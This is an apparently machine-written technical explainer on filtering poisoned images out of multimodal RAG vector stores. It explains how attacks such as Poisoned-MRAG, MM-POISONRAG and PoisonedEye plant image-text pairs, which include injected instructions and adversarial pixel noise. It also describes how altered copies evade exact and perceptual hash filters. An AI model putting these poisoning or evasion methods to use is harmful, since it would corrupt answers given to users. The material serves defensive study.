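# Anomaly and Near-Duplicate Filters for Detecting Poisoned Images in Vector Stores

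## How poisoned images enter a vector store and what a filter can measure

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model fetches documents from a stored collection and uses them to answer a question. In multimodal RAG, the collection holds images, usually paired with short texts. The system keeps the collection in a vector store, a database that represents each item as a list of numbers and returns the items closest to a query. These collections often draw on sources that outsiders can contribute to, such as Wikipedia pages or product listings. A poisoned image is one that an attacker adds to the store so that the system will retrieve it and change its answer.

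Operators can try to catch poisoned images with statistical filters. A filter scores each item, for instance by its distance from its nearest neighbours, and flags the item if the score crosses a threshold. Several of these filters were first built to defend text collections, and some transfer to images better than others.

### From upload to answer

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of the White House with a caption. The system passes the photograph through an encoder, a neural network that turns an input into a list of numbers (a vector) called an embedding. Similar inputs get embeddings that lie close together. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, and both produce vectors in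 the same space. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and raises the similarity of every image to its own text while lowering its similarity to the other texts in the batch.

For the uploaded photograph, the image encoder first produces a vector of features $f$. A learned matrix $W$ then projects $f$ into the shared space, and a last step, called L2 normalisation, divides the result by its own length:

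$$e = \frac{Wf}{\lVert Wf \rVert}$$

Every embedding therefore has length exactly 1, and only its direction carries information. The store saves $e$ alongside the photograph.

Later a user sends a picture of the same building and asks which building it is. The system encodes the query in the same way and computes its cosine similarity to each stored entry, $\cos(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$. For vectors of length 1 this is the dot product, and the squared distance between them is $2(1 - \cos(u,v))$, so the closest entries are also the most similar. The store returns the $k$ entries with the highest scores, which is called top-k retrieval. *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), an attack on stores of image-text pairs, used $k = 3$. Some systems add a second model, a reranker, to trim the candidates. Finally, a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures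 and text, receives the question with the retrieved entries and writes the answer.

Systems differ in which vectors they compare. Liu and colleagues matched a query containing an image and text against stored image-text pairs. In *MM-POISONRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that compares a user's typed question directly with stored images. *Vis-Poison* (2026), a study of attackers who add only images, also covers systems that find images through machine-written captions. A filter that tests embeddings can only examine the vectors in the store. If a stored vector encodes a caption, altering a detail that the captioning model leaves out does not change the vector.

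### The gap between image and text embeddings

CLIP places images and texts in the same space but in separate regions. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found this separation in *Mind the Gap* when they embedded 5,000 images and their captions, and they named it the modality gap. They measured it as the distance between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding, which was 0.82 out of a possible 2 for vectors of length 1.

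Each region is also narrow. Pairs of images from the sample had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 under CLIP's image encoder, and pairs of captions averaged 0.51 under its text encoder. Vectors pointing in random directions would average about 0. If these figures and the distance of 0.82 describe the same vectors, the average similarity between an image and an unrelated caption is roughly 0.15. So a photograph of a dog typically lies closer to a photograph of a bridge than to the words "a photo of a dog". Retrieval still works because the right image only needs to be more similar to the query than the other images are.

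Researchers disagree about the cause. Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the encoders' random starting weights, which already put each encoder's outputs in a narrow cone of its own, and argued that training then preserves the separation. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, put that explanation under pressure with a simple experiment. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and fed both with pictures of handwritten digits, so that neither the weights nor the type of data could separate them, and a gap still opened early in training. Their explanation starts from the training loss. For an image $i$ the loss shrinks as this fraction grows:

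$$P_i = \frac{\exp(a_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(a_{ij}/\tau)}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ to text $j$, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences. Training pulls true pairs together to increase the numerator, but it can also shrink the denominator by moving all images away from all texts. Nothing prevents this, because the two encoders share no weights. This separation appeared only at low temperatures, and CLIP's own temperature settles at 0.01. When Mager and colleagues added comparisons within each modality to the loss, the gap shrank and retrieval on a standard captioning dataset remained as good.

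A filter that flags embeddings far from the rest needs a defined set of embeddings to compare against. In a store that mixes images and texts, a density test (which looks for embeddings unusually far from their nearest neighbours) would compare two populations that sit apart even without poisoning. An image whose embedding has moved towards the text region is unusual among images but matches typed questions very well, and Ha and colleagues built one of their attacks on this. The distance between image and text embeddings also depends on how the encoder was trained, so a threshold tuned on one encoder may not suit another.

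### What the attacker can do

Published threat models, which define what an attacker can and cannot do, share basic assumptions. Ha and colleagues assume the attacker can add a limited number of entries but cannot alter existing ones. Liu and colleagues also assume the attacker cannot see the store's contents or the model that writes the answers. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 13 attacks that mostly concerns text, rules out changes to the retriever or the user's question. An attacker can add entries without direct access to the database. For example, Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker can edit a Wikipedia page and wait for the system to collect it.

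Attacks differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Some use the retriever's parameters, while others use only a similar public model. Many assume the attacker knows the exact question a user will ask, but *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) drops that assumption as unrealistic. Whether the attacker knows about the filter matters most to a defender. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack, and testing a filter only against attackers who don't know about it is a weak test.

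Whatever the attacker knows, a poisoned entry must meet two conditions, which Liu and colleagues adopt from earlier work on text. It must score higher against the target query than the clean entries do, or the system won't retrieve it. Once retrieved, it must lead the model to the attacker's answer, such as "Buckingham Palace" for a photograph of the White House. Embedding tests are relevant to the first condition, but the second can depend entirely on the caption or a small detail in the image.

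Attackers have met these conditions with three patterns of injection. One is mass injection, in which the attacker adds many copies or variants of one item for a single query. Liu and colleagues added five image-text pairs per target query to a system that retrieves three, so the poisoned pairs can fill every slot and leave the model no clean entry for comparison. In the simpler of their two attacks, all five pairs use the same image with differently worded texts.

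An attacker can also insert a single image per query, as in Ha and colleagues' targeted attack. A filter then has no group of images to find, and the image can be an ordinary-looking generated picture with a plausible but false caption. The attack is weaker when the model reads more than one retrieved entry, because a true entry often appears beside the false one. Ha and colleagues found this on a benchmark whose questions draw on two entries.

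At the other extreme, one image targets all queries. Its embedding sits near the centre of the region where typed questions fall, so it ranks high for nearly any of them. Ha and colleagues needed one such entry when they had full access to the retriever, the reranker and the answering model, and used five when they knew only the retriever. They used this attack to ruin answers generally, not to produce a particular false answer to each question. Such an image becomes a hub, an item that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries.

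### From text filters to image filters

Two filters for text supply the starting point. The first is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text word by word (strictly, in word fragments called tokens) and gives each word a probability in view of the words before it. For a text of $n$ words,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

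If the model gave every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Ordinary prose has low perplexity, while the near-random strings that some automated attacks produce have very high perplexity, so a perplexity filter removes texts above a threshold. The second filter removes duplicates. It computes a hash of each text, a fixed-length fingerprint such as SHA-256 that changes completely when a single character changes, and deletes entries whose hashes match.

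In *PoisonedRAG*, the best-known attack on text RAG, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested perplexity filtering and duplicate removal on their own poisoned texts. Any perplexity threshold that caught most of the poisoned texts also flagged a large share of the clean ones. They suspected this was because the poisoned texts were well written, since GPT-4 had written most of each one and the rest was the target question itself. In the 2024 preprint, the attack's success rates with and without duplicate removal are identical to two decimals on all three question sets, because GPT-4 had worded each poisoned text differently.

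Duplicate removal carries over directly from text to images, since an image file is also a string of bytes. Perplexity filtering doesn't carry over because it needs a model that assigns probabilities to successive words, and a CLIP encoder returns an embedding without a probability. Image filters therefore use other signs that a picture is unnatural or out of place, and they differ mainly in what they measure.

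| Quantity measured | Image filter | What it flags | Nearest text filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| File bytes | Exact hash, such as SHA-256 | A file identical to another file in the store | Duplicate removal |
| Appearance | Perceptual hash, a short bit string computed so that similar images get similar strings | A near-duplicate: an image that differs from another only by resizing, recompression or slight noise | Duplicate removal, made tolerant of small edits |
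| Position of the embedding | Clustering and density tests | A group packed unusually tightly, or a density outlier, which lies unusually far from its nearest neighbours | The same tests on text embeddings |
| Length of the vector | Norm check | A vector longer than clean vectors usually are | The same check on text embeddings |
| Retrieval counts | Hub detection | An image that ranks near the top for unusually many queries | The same count on texts |
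| Response to small pixel changes | Feature squeezing, which compares a model's output before and after a slight simplification of the image | An image whose output shifts sharply | Perplexity |

Different injection patterns show up in different rows of the table. Five injected pairs that share one picture produce identical or nearly identical files and a tight cluster of embeddings. An image meant to match all queries has a high retrieval count and probably an unusual position among the embeddings. One well-made picture per query shows none of these signs. Only the measurement in the last row is likely to detect it, and only if the attacker has altered the pixels to raise its similarity.

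CLIP's normalisation sets every vector's length to 1, so the length check in the table is useful only if the operator keeps the lengths from before that step. Length becomes informative in stores that rank by raw dot product, where a longer vector can score higher. Zhang and colleagues found that text retrieval is easier to poison when it ranks by dot product than by cosine similarity.

### How researchers score a filter

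A filter's detection rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. If a filter flags 4 of 5 poisoned images and 30 of 1,000 clean ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 3%. Some papers report the miss rate, or false negative rate, which is 100% minus the detection rate. Others report detection accuracy, the share of all items that a filter classifies correctly. Accuracy is nearly useless when poison is rare, because a filter that flagged nothing in a store of 481,782 entries, 5 of them poisoned, would be 99.999% accurate.

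Both main rates depend on the threshold, which the defender has to set without knowing the poison. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), a defence for text, assumes that the defender knows neither the attacker's method nor the number of poisoned texts. Defenders usually set the threshold from clean items alone. For the norm check on text, *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) sets the limit at the largest vector length among 1,000 randomly chosen clean texts.

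Researchers compare filters without fixing a threshold by plotting each filter's detection rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold and reporting the area under the curve (AUROC). This area equals the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen poisoned item a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

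A filter with a high AUROC can still fail at the threshold its operator has chosen. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested ten defences for text RAG and padded some of the poisoned documents with shuffled words to match the length of clean ones. One scoring model, which they had built themselves, still had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the poison at its deployed threshold. With the threshold reset to allow 5% false positives, it missed 32.1%, so part of the loss came from calibration and part from a weaker signal. They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences, 12 of which gave no false positive rate for the threshold in use.

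Zou and colleagues' code puts the target question at the start of each poisoned text. In the same study, Kumar and Sahaym deleted that question and changed nothing else. The miss rate of one published filter rose from 19.1% to 76.3%, although 93% of the passages still reached the retrieved results. Liu and colleagues also put the query text at the start of their poisoned captions. A filter that checks those captions could do well by detecting this placement, which a real attacker has no reason to copy.

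Two further measures describe the attack itself. ASR-R, the attack success rate for retrieval, is how often the system fetches the poison. ASR-G, the attack success rate for generation, is how often the model then gives the attacker's answer. Liu and colleagues describe ASR-R in words as a share of the poisoned pairs, but their formula averages over target queries. The formula must be the correct definition, because they report values of 1.00, and a system that retrieves three entries can fetch at most three of five injected pairs. ASR-R and ASR-G can differ widely. In one of their comparison attacks on a store of 335,135 pairs, ASR-R was 0.63 and ASR-G was 0.32.

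Detecting more poisoned images also does not necessarily lower the attack success rate. If there are five poisoned pairs and the system retrieves three, a filter that removes two of the five has a detection rate of 40%, but the attack may succeed just as often because the remaining three can still fill all the slots. A fair test therefore includes ASR-R and ASR-G with the filter switched on, along with the filter's own two rates.

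### Why a small false positive rate can still be too large

The larger of Liu and colleagues' two stores, drawn from the question-answering benchmark InfoSeek, held 481,782 clean pairs before they added any poison. Ha and colleagues calibrated their multimodal detectors to a false positive rate of 5%. If a store of that size contained 5 poisoned entries, a filter with that rate would flag about 24,000 clean ones. Even if it also caught all 5 poisoned entries, only about one alarm in 4,800 would be true. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each flagged image would need about 67 hours to check them all.

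Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When the target is very rare, errors on the large clean majority outnumber the correct detections. Even a stricter threshold, set at the most extreme of 1,000 clean items, should wrongly flag about one clean item in 1,001, which here means some 480 false alarms for 5 true ones. For half the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 96,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a filter does that well takes roughly 290,000 clean images without a false alarm.

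An operator can improve the odds that a flagged image is poisoned by filtering only the images retrieved for each query. Kumar and Sahaym sort text defences by the stage at which they act. Exact duplicate removal can run over the whole store in advance, while many newer methods check the retrieved documents just before the model reads them. All three images retrieved for an attacked query may be poisoned, but attacked queries are rare. If one query in 1,000 is a target and each query retrieves three images, a 5% false positive rate produces about 150 false alarms for every 3 true ones.

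False alarms at this stage also do immediate harm, because the filter removes evidence that the model needed. If errors on the three images are independent, one clean query in seven loses at least one of them. The actual false-alarm rate may also differ from the operator's target. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests on text, an outlier test on embeddings with a threshold set to flag 1% of clean documents flagged 10.3%.

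## Removing exact duplicates: the Poisoned-MRAG test

Exact duplicate removal avoids most of these false alarms because two different files almost never produce the same hash. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues tested this filter on images against both versions of their Poisoned-MRAG attack. The filter weakened the version that reuses one image but had no effect on the version that makes a new image for each entry.

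### How a cryptographic hash finds identical files

SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash function standardised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The algorithm pads the file to a multiple of 512 bits and splits it into 512-bit blocks. It starts from a fixed 256-bit state and mixes in each block through 64 rounds of additions, bit rotations and logical operations. The final state is the hash.

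Each block's result feeds into the next, so a change anywhere in the file affects the final state. Flipping a single bit changes about half of the 256 output bits, so the hashes of two nearly identical photographs look unrelated. Cryptographers want this property because it stops anyone from gradually adjusting a file to produce a chosen hash.

To remove duplicates, a system hashes each file as it arrives and looks up the hash in a table of earlier hashes. For a store the size of InfoSeek (481,782 files), one lookup per file replaces about 116 billion pairwise comparisons. The chance that any two different files among $n$ share a hash is about $n^2 / 2^{257}$, or around $10^{-66}$ for a store of this size, so a match means the bytes are identical.

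Images can also match in a store that no one has attacked. An encyclopedia may use one photograph on several pages, and a shop may use one picture for every size of a shirt. If 2% of the entries in a store the size of InfoSeek were repeats of this kind, the filter would delete about 9,600 clean entries, along with their texts. An operator could instead keep one copy of the image and attach all the texts to it, but this would also keep any poisoned texts that came with the copies.

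### Two ways of choosing the image

Liu and colleagues attacked two stores of image-text pairs. The larger comes from InfoSeek, a set of factual questions about what pictures show, and the smaller from OVEN, a benchmark in which models identify what is in a picture. The text in each of the five injected pairs supports the attacker's answer, and the two attacks differ in the image paired with that text.

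The dirty-label attack uses the user's query image in all five pairs. The label is "dirty" because the image and text contradict each other.

A copied image scores very well. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *DSPrompt*, a defence for these systems, describe a standard way to compare pairs, in which the system adds the image embedding to the text embedding and scales the sum to length 1. Let $a$ be the similarity between the query's image and the stored image, and $b$ the similarity between the two texts. If every image-text similarity has the same value $c$, the score works out as

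$$\text{score} = \frac{a + b + 2c}{2 + 2c}$$

For a copied image, $a$ is exactly 1. With $c = 0.15$, the rough CLIP figure from earlier, the poisoned pair scores 0.91 if its text has a similarity of $b = 0.8$ to the question. A clean pair with a different photograph of the same building might have $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$, which gives 0.74. These similarities are only illustrative, but they show why the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the retriever.

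The attacker needs the user's picture in advance. This is plausible when people search with a widely shared press or product photograph, but much less so when they upload a photo they have just taken. The 13-attack benchmark mentioned earlier makes the same assumption, since all of its multimodal attacks reuse the query image. Its finding that multimodal systems remain vulnerable is therefore based on the kind of image that a hash can match most easily.

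In the clean-label attack, the picture agrees with its text. The attacker generates an image that fits the false text and then adjusts its pixels so that the pair's embedding moves towards the target query. The adjustment $\delta$ has to stay within a limit $\epsilon$ for every pixel value:

$$\max_{\lvert \delta_i \rvert \le \epsilon} \; \text{sim}\big(\Phi(q), \Phi(I_0 + \delta,\, T)\big)$$

Here $I_0$ is the generated image, $T$ its text, $q$ the query and $\Phi$ the encoder. The attacker needs an encoder to optimise against to find a good $\delta$, so this attack takes more technical knowledge than copying a picture.

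Liu and colleagues tried noise limits of 8, 16 and 32 out of 255. Digital images usually store each pixel's red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so these limits let each number change by about 3%, 6% and 13% of its range. A larger limit lets the attacker raise the similarity further but makes the noise easier to see. The choice of limit doesn't affect filtering by cryptographic hash, because any change to the image file changes its hash.

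### What happened when the filter ran

The duplicate test came from PoisonedRAG, the text attack described earlier. Liu and colleagues applied SHA-256 to their own poisoned pairs and measured both success rates again.

| Store | Attack | ASR-R, no filter | ASR-R, duplicates removed | ASR-G, no filter | ASR-G, duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek | Dirty-label | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
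| InfoSeek | Clean-label | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| OVEN | Dirty-label | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| OVEN | Clean-label | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The five dirty-label pairs have different texts, so hashing each whole pair would have removed none of them. The filter must have matched the image files, which leaves one of the five pairs in the store. That pair can fill only one of the three retrieved slots, which gives the figure of 0.33.

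After filtering, each target query contributes either one third or zero to the average. For the average to round to 0.33, the surviving pair must have been among the top three for at least 97.5% of the target queries. The filter reduced the amount of poison the model read, but almost every target query still returned some.

The filter removed four of every five dirty-label pairs, a detection rate of 80% if the remaining pair counts as a miss. Attack success fell by only 45% on InfoSeek and 19% on OVEN. With two clean entries beside the poisoned one, the models still gave the attacker's answer in 54% of cases on InfoSeek and 78% on OVEN, whereas picking one of the three entries at random would have given it about a third of the time.

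The most likely reason is that the three entries are not equally useful. The poisoned text opens with the user's question and then answers it, while a clean entry may describe a similar building, or the right building without the fact the user asked for. The poisoned entry also contains the exact picture the user sent, while a clean entry has at best another view of the same thing. A model that favours the most relevant evidence would therefore tend to use the poisoned entry. This may also explain the gap between the two stores, if InfoSeek's clean neighbours contain the true answer more often than OVEN's do, but the success rates alone are not enough to confirm this.

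A single poisoned entry was also enough in other experiments. In *Vis-Poison*, the image-only attack introduced earlier, models that saw the poisoned picture alone gave the attacker's answer in 70.6% of 180 sampled cases. Adding the next two retrieved images lowered the rate only to 63.1%.

An operator could try to catch the last dirty-label copy by hashing the user's picture as well. In this attack the stored file and the query file are the same, so an exact match would be a reason to look more closely. The check would also flag an honest user who saves a picture from Wikipedia and asks about it in a system built on Wikipedia. It would work only if the picture reached the system unaltered, and many apps compress uploads.

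### Why a changed file escapes

The clean-label results stayed the same to two decimal places because no two injected images had the same bytes. The attacker didn't have to plan for the filter, because generating and optimising images separately normally produces different files.

PoisonedRAG's texts also escaped duplicate removal because each was worded differently. Liu and colleagues' dirty-label attack is the exception because it uses the same file five times, which is convenient for the attacker but not necessary. The attack made no attempt to avoid the filter, so the drop in ASR-R to 0.33 is the result for an unprepared attacker. If each copy differed from the others by even one byte, their hashes would not match, and ASR-R should return to about 1.00.

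A file can change in this way without any ill intent. Saving a photograph again as a JPEG rewrites most of its bytes, and websites routinely resize or recompress uploaded images. Even changing the date in a file's metadata gives it a new hash, though the pixels stay the same. Operators can avoid this last problem by hashing the decoded pixels instead of the file. This also matches copies converted losslessly between formats, but changing a single pixel still changes the hash.

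Changing one colour value of one pixel by a single step barely moves the image's embedding, because CLIP's standard models read 150,528 such values (224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each). The altered copy therefore ranks as high as the original. An attacker can change a file's bytes to evade the exact-duplicate filter while keeping the similarity that retrieval depends on. Perceptual hashes tolerate small edits, so they can catch some of these copies.

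### Attacks that need only one entry

An attacker who adds only one item leaves no duplicates to remove. *PoisonedEye*, an attack presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, injects one poisoned image-text pair. One version moves the image's embedding towards the centre of a class of pictures, so that the pair is retrieved for many queries from that class. Unlike the dirty-label attack, this version doesn't require the attacker to have the user's exact picture.

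Liu, Lai and colleagues ran this version while testing their defence. On queries from Places365, a set of scene photographs, the undefended system retrieved the poison among its top three entries for 88% of queries and gave the attacker's answer for 81%. On ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs of objects and animals, the figures were 89% and 63%. If the attack can succeed only when the system retrieves the poison, one poisoned entry among three produced the attacker's answer in about 92% of the cases where it was retrieved on Places365 and 71% on ImageNet. Both shares are within or above the range that the surviving dirty-label copy reached.

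The poisoned text in PoisonedEye contains instructions aimed at the model. The text checker used in *Vis-Poison*, which combined a detector for manipulative prompts with fact-checking on the web, blocked every PoisonedEye sample. Hashing alone would have let all of them through.

Clean-label pairs are harder to detect by inspection. Liu, Lai and colleagues repeated the clean-label attack on InfoSeek, and the poison ranked first for every query. It changed the answer in 60% of cases, compared with 94% in the original study. Retrieval was nearly perfect in both studies, so the difference probably comes from the answering model or the wording of the poisoned texts.

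Poisoned-MRAG then added RoCLIP to re-rank retrieved entries by how well their image and text agree. This lowered the attack's success rate only from 60% to 58%. A clean-label image is made to agree with its text, so checking agreement does little to detect it. The same check should work better against dirty-label pairs, where the image and text conflict.

Their own defence changes the encoder instead of screening the store. It inserts a few learned vectors into each layer of a frozen CLIP-style encoder and trains them against a simulated attacker who keeps producing new poisoned pairs. This is meant to make the encoder less sensitive to the pixel noise that a clean-label attack relies on. On InfoSeek, poison retrieval fell from 100% to 18% and attack success from 60% to 12%, although the training had not included this attack. Retrieval of clean entries stayed at about 93% of its normal level.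 The operator has to embed the whole store again with the altered encoder, which is much more work than computing hashes.

Besides duplicate removal, Liu and colleagues tested three other defences, including paraphrasing and purification, and judged all four to be of limited use against Poisoned-MRAG. These results come from the March 2025 version of the study. *Vis-Poison* cites a 2026 paper, *MRAG-Corrupter*, which has the same seven authors and almost the same subtitle and appears to be a later version of the study.

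## Perceptual hashing: matching altered copies of an image

A perceptual hash reflects an image's appearance, not its bytes, so re-saving a photograph changes few or none of the hash's bits. An operator can therefore find altered copies by looking for hashes that differ in only a few bits.

No published study appears to have tested perceptual hashing on a multimodal RAG store under attack. Liu and colleagues compared images by SHA-256 only. The best evidence comes from online platforms, which use perceptual hashes to recognise known illegal or copyrighted pictures. Researchers have publicly attacked several of these hashes.

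### How the algorithms work

The difference hash, or dHash, is the simplest of the common algorithms. According to the documentation of DataEval, a software library for checking datasets, dHash reduces the image to a greyscale picture 9 pixels wide and 8 pixels high. It then compares neighbouring pixels in each row and writes a 1 if the brightness rises and a 0 if it doesn't. Eight rows of eight comparisons give 64 bits. Brightening the whole picture changes few of them, because each bit records only which of two neighbours is brighter.

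The algorithm known as pHash works with broad patterns of light and dark. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, describe its steps. The program converts the image to greyscale, blurs it and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels. It then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns ranging from slow shading to fine texture. For a picture with brightness $X_{xy}$, the strength of each pattern is

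$$C_{uv} = \alpha_u \alpha_v \sum_{x=0}^{31}\sum_{y=0}^{31} X_{xy}\,\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{32}\left(x+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)u\right]\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{32}\left(y+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)v\right]$$

where $u$ and $v$ set how fast the pattern varies in each direction and the $\alpha$ terms are scaling constants. The program keeps the 64 strengths for which $u$ and $v$ run from 1 to 8, finds their median, and writes a 1 for each strength above it. JPEG compression and resizing mostly disturb fine texture, which these 64 numbers leave out.

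Meta's PDQ extends the same idea to a longer hash. It shrinks the image to 64 by 64 pixels and keeps a 16 by 16 block of DCT values, which gives 256 bits. It also attaches a quality score, so an operator can discard hashes of images with too little detail to compare. Meta's documentation recommends treating two images as a match when at most 31 of the 256 bits differ.

Newer systems replace the hand-designed steps with a neural network. Apple announced NeuralHash in 2021 to find known child abuse images among photos being uploaded to iCloud. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted its components from a Mac for *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. The network turns an image of 360 by 360 pixels into 128 numbers, much as CLIP produces an embedding. Multiplying these by a fixed matrix gives 96 numbers, and the sign of each one sets one bit of the hash.

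Microsoft's PhotoDNA is older and widely used, but Microsoft restricts access to it, so McKeown and Buchanan (2022) left it out of their large comparison in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*.

### Counting the bits that differ

The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of positions at which their bits differ. The grid below shows the dHash rule applied to three pictures, each 4 pixels wide and 3 pixels high, with brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

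| Row | Original | Bits | Brightened copy | Bits | Unrelated picture | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 90, 120, 110 | 1 1 0 | 62, 109, 141, 131 | 1 1 0 | 50, 120, 90, 70 | 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 60, 55, 130, 140 | 0 1 1 | 79, 80, 149, 161 | 1 1 1 | 30, 45, 20, 60 | 1 0 1 |
| 3 | 200, 180, 90, 95 | 0 0 1 | 219, 201, 112, 114 | 0 0 1 | 80, 120, 60, 75 | 1 0 1 |

Every pixel in the brightened copy has a new value, but only one of its nine hash bits differs from the original's. That bit compares two pixels that were almost equally bright, so a small error reversed their order. The unrelated picture's hash differs from the original's in four bits, about as many as expected by chance.

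Operators of 64-bit hashes often work with a threshold of around 10. If each bit were an independent coin toss, the chance that two unrelated images fell within that distance would be

$$P(d \le 10) = \frac{1}{2^{64}}\sum_{i=0}^{10}\binom{64}{i} \approx \frac{1.84 \times 10^{11}}{1.84 \times 10^{19}} \approx 10^{-8}$$

or about 1 in 100 million. That is small for one pair, but a store the size of InfoSeek contains about 116 billion pairs. Even with ideal hashes, roughly 1,160 pairs of unrelated images would match. For PDQ at a distance of 31, the same calculation gives around $10^{-37}$, so chance matches between ideal 256-bit hashes would practically never occur.

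### Why real photographs collide more often

Jain and colleagues measured false matches on real images. They removed duplicates from ImageNet, leaving 1,179,448 images, then put 100,000 of these in a database and compared 500,000 others against it. Their estimates imply that under pHash, at a distance of 10, about 2.3% of the outside images matched something in the database, compared with 0.1% if the hash bits were independent coin tosses. At a stricter distance of 6, about 0.04% matched, roughly a thousand times the rate for independent coin tosses.

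Part of the excess comes from the algorithm. Because pHash splits its values at the median, each hash normally contains exactly 32 ones and 32 zeros. Two such strings always differ in an even number of bits, and the chance that they fall within 10 bits of each other is about 1 in 44 million, roughly double the coin-toss figure.

Similar layouts among the photographs probably account for most of the rest. Outdoor scenes tend to have a bright sky above darker ground, and product pictures show one object in the middle of a plain background. Images that share a layout tend to agree on many bits at once. Some duplicates may also have survived the clean-up of ImageNet, which would inflate the measured rate.

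Average distances hide this problem. McKeown and Buchanan compared each image in a set of one million from Flickr with 50 others chosen at random, for about 50 million pairs. The mean pHash distance was 49% of the bits, almost exactly the 50% expected from random bits, yet the closest pair differed in only 6 of 64 bits. Under PDQ, the closest pair differed in 10 of 256 bits, which is essentially impossible by chance. The PDQ pair were probably versions of the same photograph, since the researchers had removed only byte-identical files.

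Adding the same decoration to unrelated images makes their perceptual hashes more similar. When McKeown and Buchanan added the same black border to every image, the mean pHash distance between unrelated images fell from 31 bits to 27. With the same watermark on every image, at least one unrelated pair had identical hashes. A shop that puts its logo and a standard frame on each product photo would create these conditions.

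The choice of algorithm also matters. A wavelet-based hash that McKeown and Buchanan tested gave 5,527 different Flickr pictures the same 64 bits. The average distance between its hashes of different pictures was 49%, close to the ideal 50%, but the distances varied so much that it behaved like a hash of about 16 independent bits.

### What ordinary edits do to a hash

McKeown and Buchanan also modified 250,000 of the pictures in seven ways and compared each modified copy with its original. The table shows their average distances, converted to bits.

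| Edit | pHash (64 bits) | PDQ (256 bits) | NeuralHash (96 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality reduced to 30% | under 1 | 2 | under 1 |
| Enlarged to 150% | under 1 | 6 | under 1 |
| Windows thumbnail, 96 pixels | 2 | 18 | 8 |
| Small watermark in a corner | 8 | 26 | 5 |
| 5% cropped from every side | 11 | 83 | 6 |
| Black border of 30 pixels | 17 | 101 | 7 |
| Mirrored | 31 | 127 | 27 |

Websites automatically recompress and resize images, but these changes leave a copy well within the usual thresholds. Mirroring makes a copy look unrelated to its original under both pHash and PDQ. A light crop is borderline for pHash at a threshold of 10 bits, since the median cropped picture differed by exactly 10. A typical cropped copy is far outside Meta's threshold of 31 for PDQ.

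NeuralHash tolerates crops and borders better, but it does not tolerate every edit. Struppek and colleagues applied common edits to 1,281,167 ImageNet images. Rotating an image by one degree changed more than 5% of the bits, and doubling the contrast changed about 37%. Flipping an image horizontally changed 29%, close to the 28% in McKeown and Buchanan's data.

An operator could catch mirrored copies by hashing each image and its mirror image and keeping the smaller of the two distances, and could catch framed copies by trimming uniform borders before hashing. The mirror check doubles the number of comparisons and so roughly doubles the false matches.

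### Attacks that move a copy out of range

An attacker who knows that a system uses perceptual hashes can search for the smallest change to an image that moves its hash beyond the matching threshold. Jain and colleagues assumed an attacker who can compute hashes but cannot see how the algorithm works. The attacker tries small random changes, estimates which direction moves the hash furthest, and adjusts the image that way. If the hash stops moving before it crosses the threshold, the attacker allows a slightly larger change and continues.

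They attacked 1,000 pictures in each of ten runs, using five hash functions at three thresholds each. Every attack succeeded except on a single picture in one run against aHash, a relative of dHash that compares each pixel with the average brightness. At the loosest thresholds, a root-mean-square change of 0.10 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough for the attack to succeed on 95.3% of pictures under dHash, 83.5% under pHash and 73.4% under PDQ.

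Jain and colleagues call changes of this size imperceptible, but 0.10 corresponds to about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, which could show in a clear sky. However, the loosest thresholds are impractical, and the stricter ones required smaller changes. For PDQ they tested distances of 70, 85 and 90, all much looser than Meta's 31, and a copy's hash needs to change less to exceed a limit of 31.

Their mathematical argument explains why such attacks are hard to prevent. If pHash skips the step that turns values into bits, the hash is a linear function $Ax$ of the shrunken picture $x$, and the rows of $A$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Adding a change $\delta$ to the picture then moves the hash by

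$$\lVert A(x+\delta) - Ax \rVert = \lVert A\delta \rVert \le \lVert \delta \rVert$$

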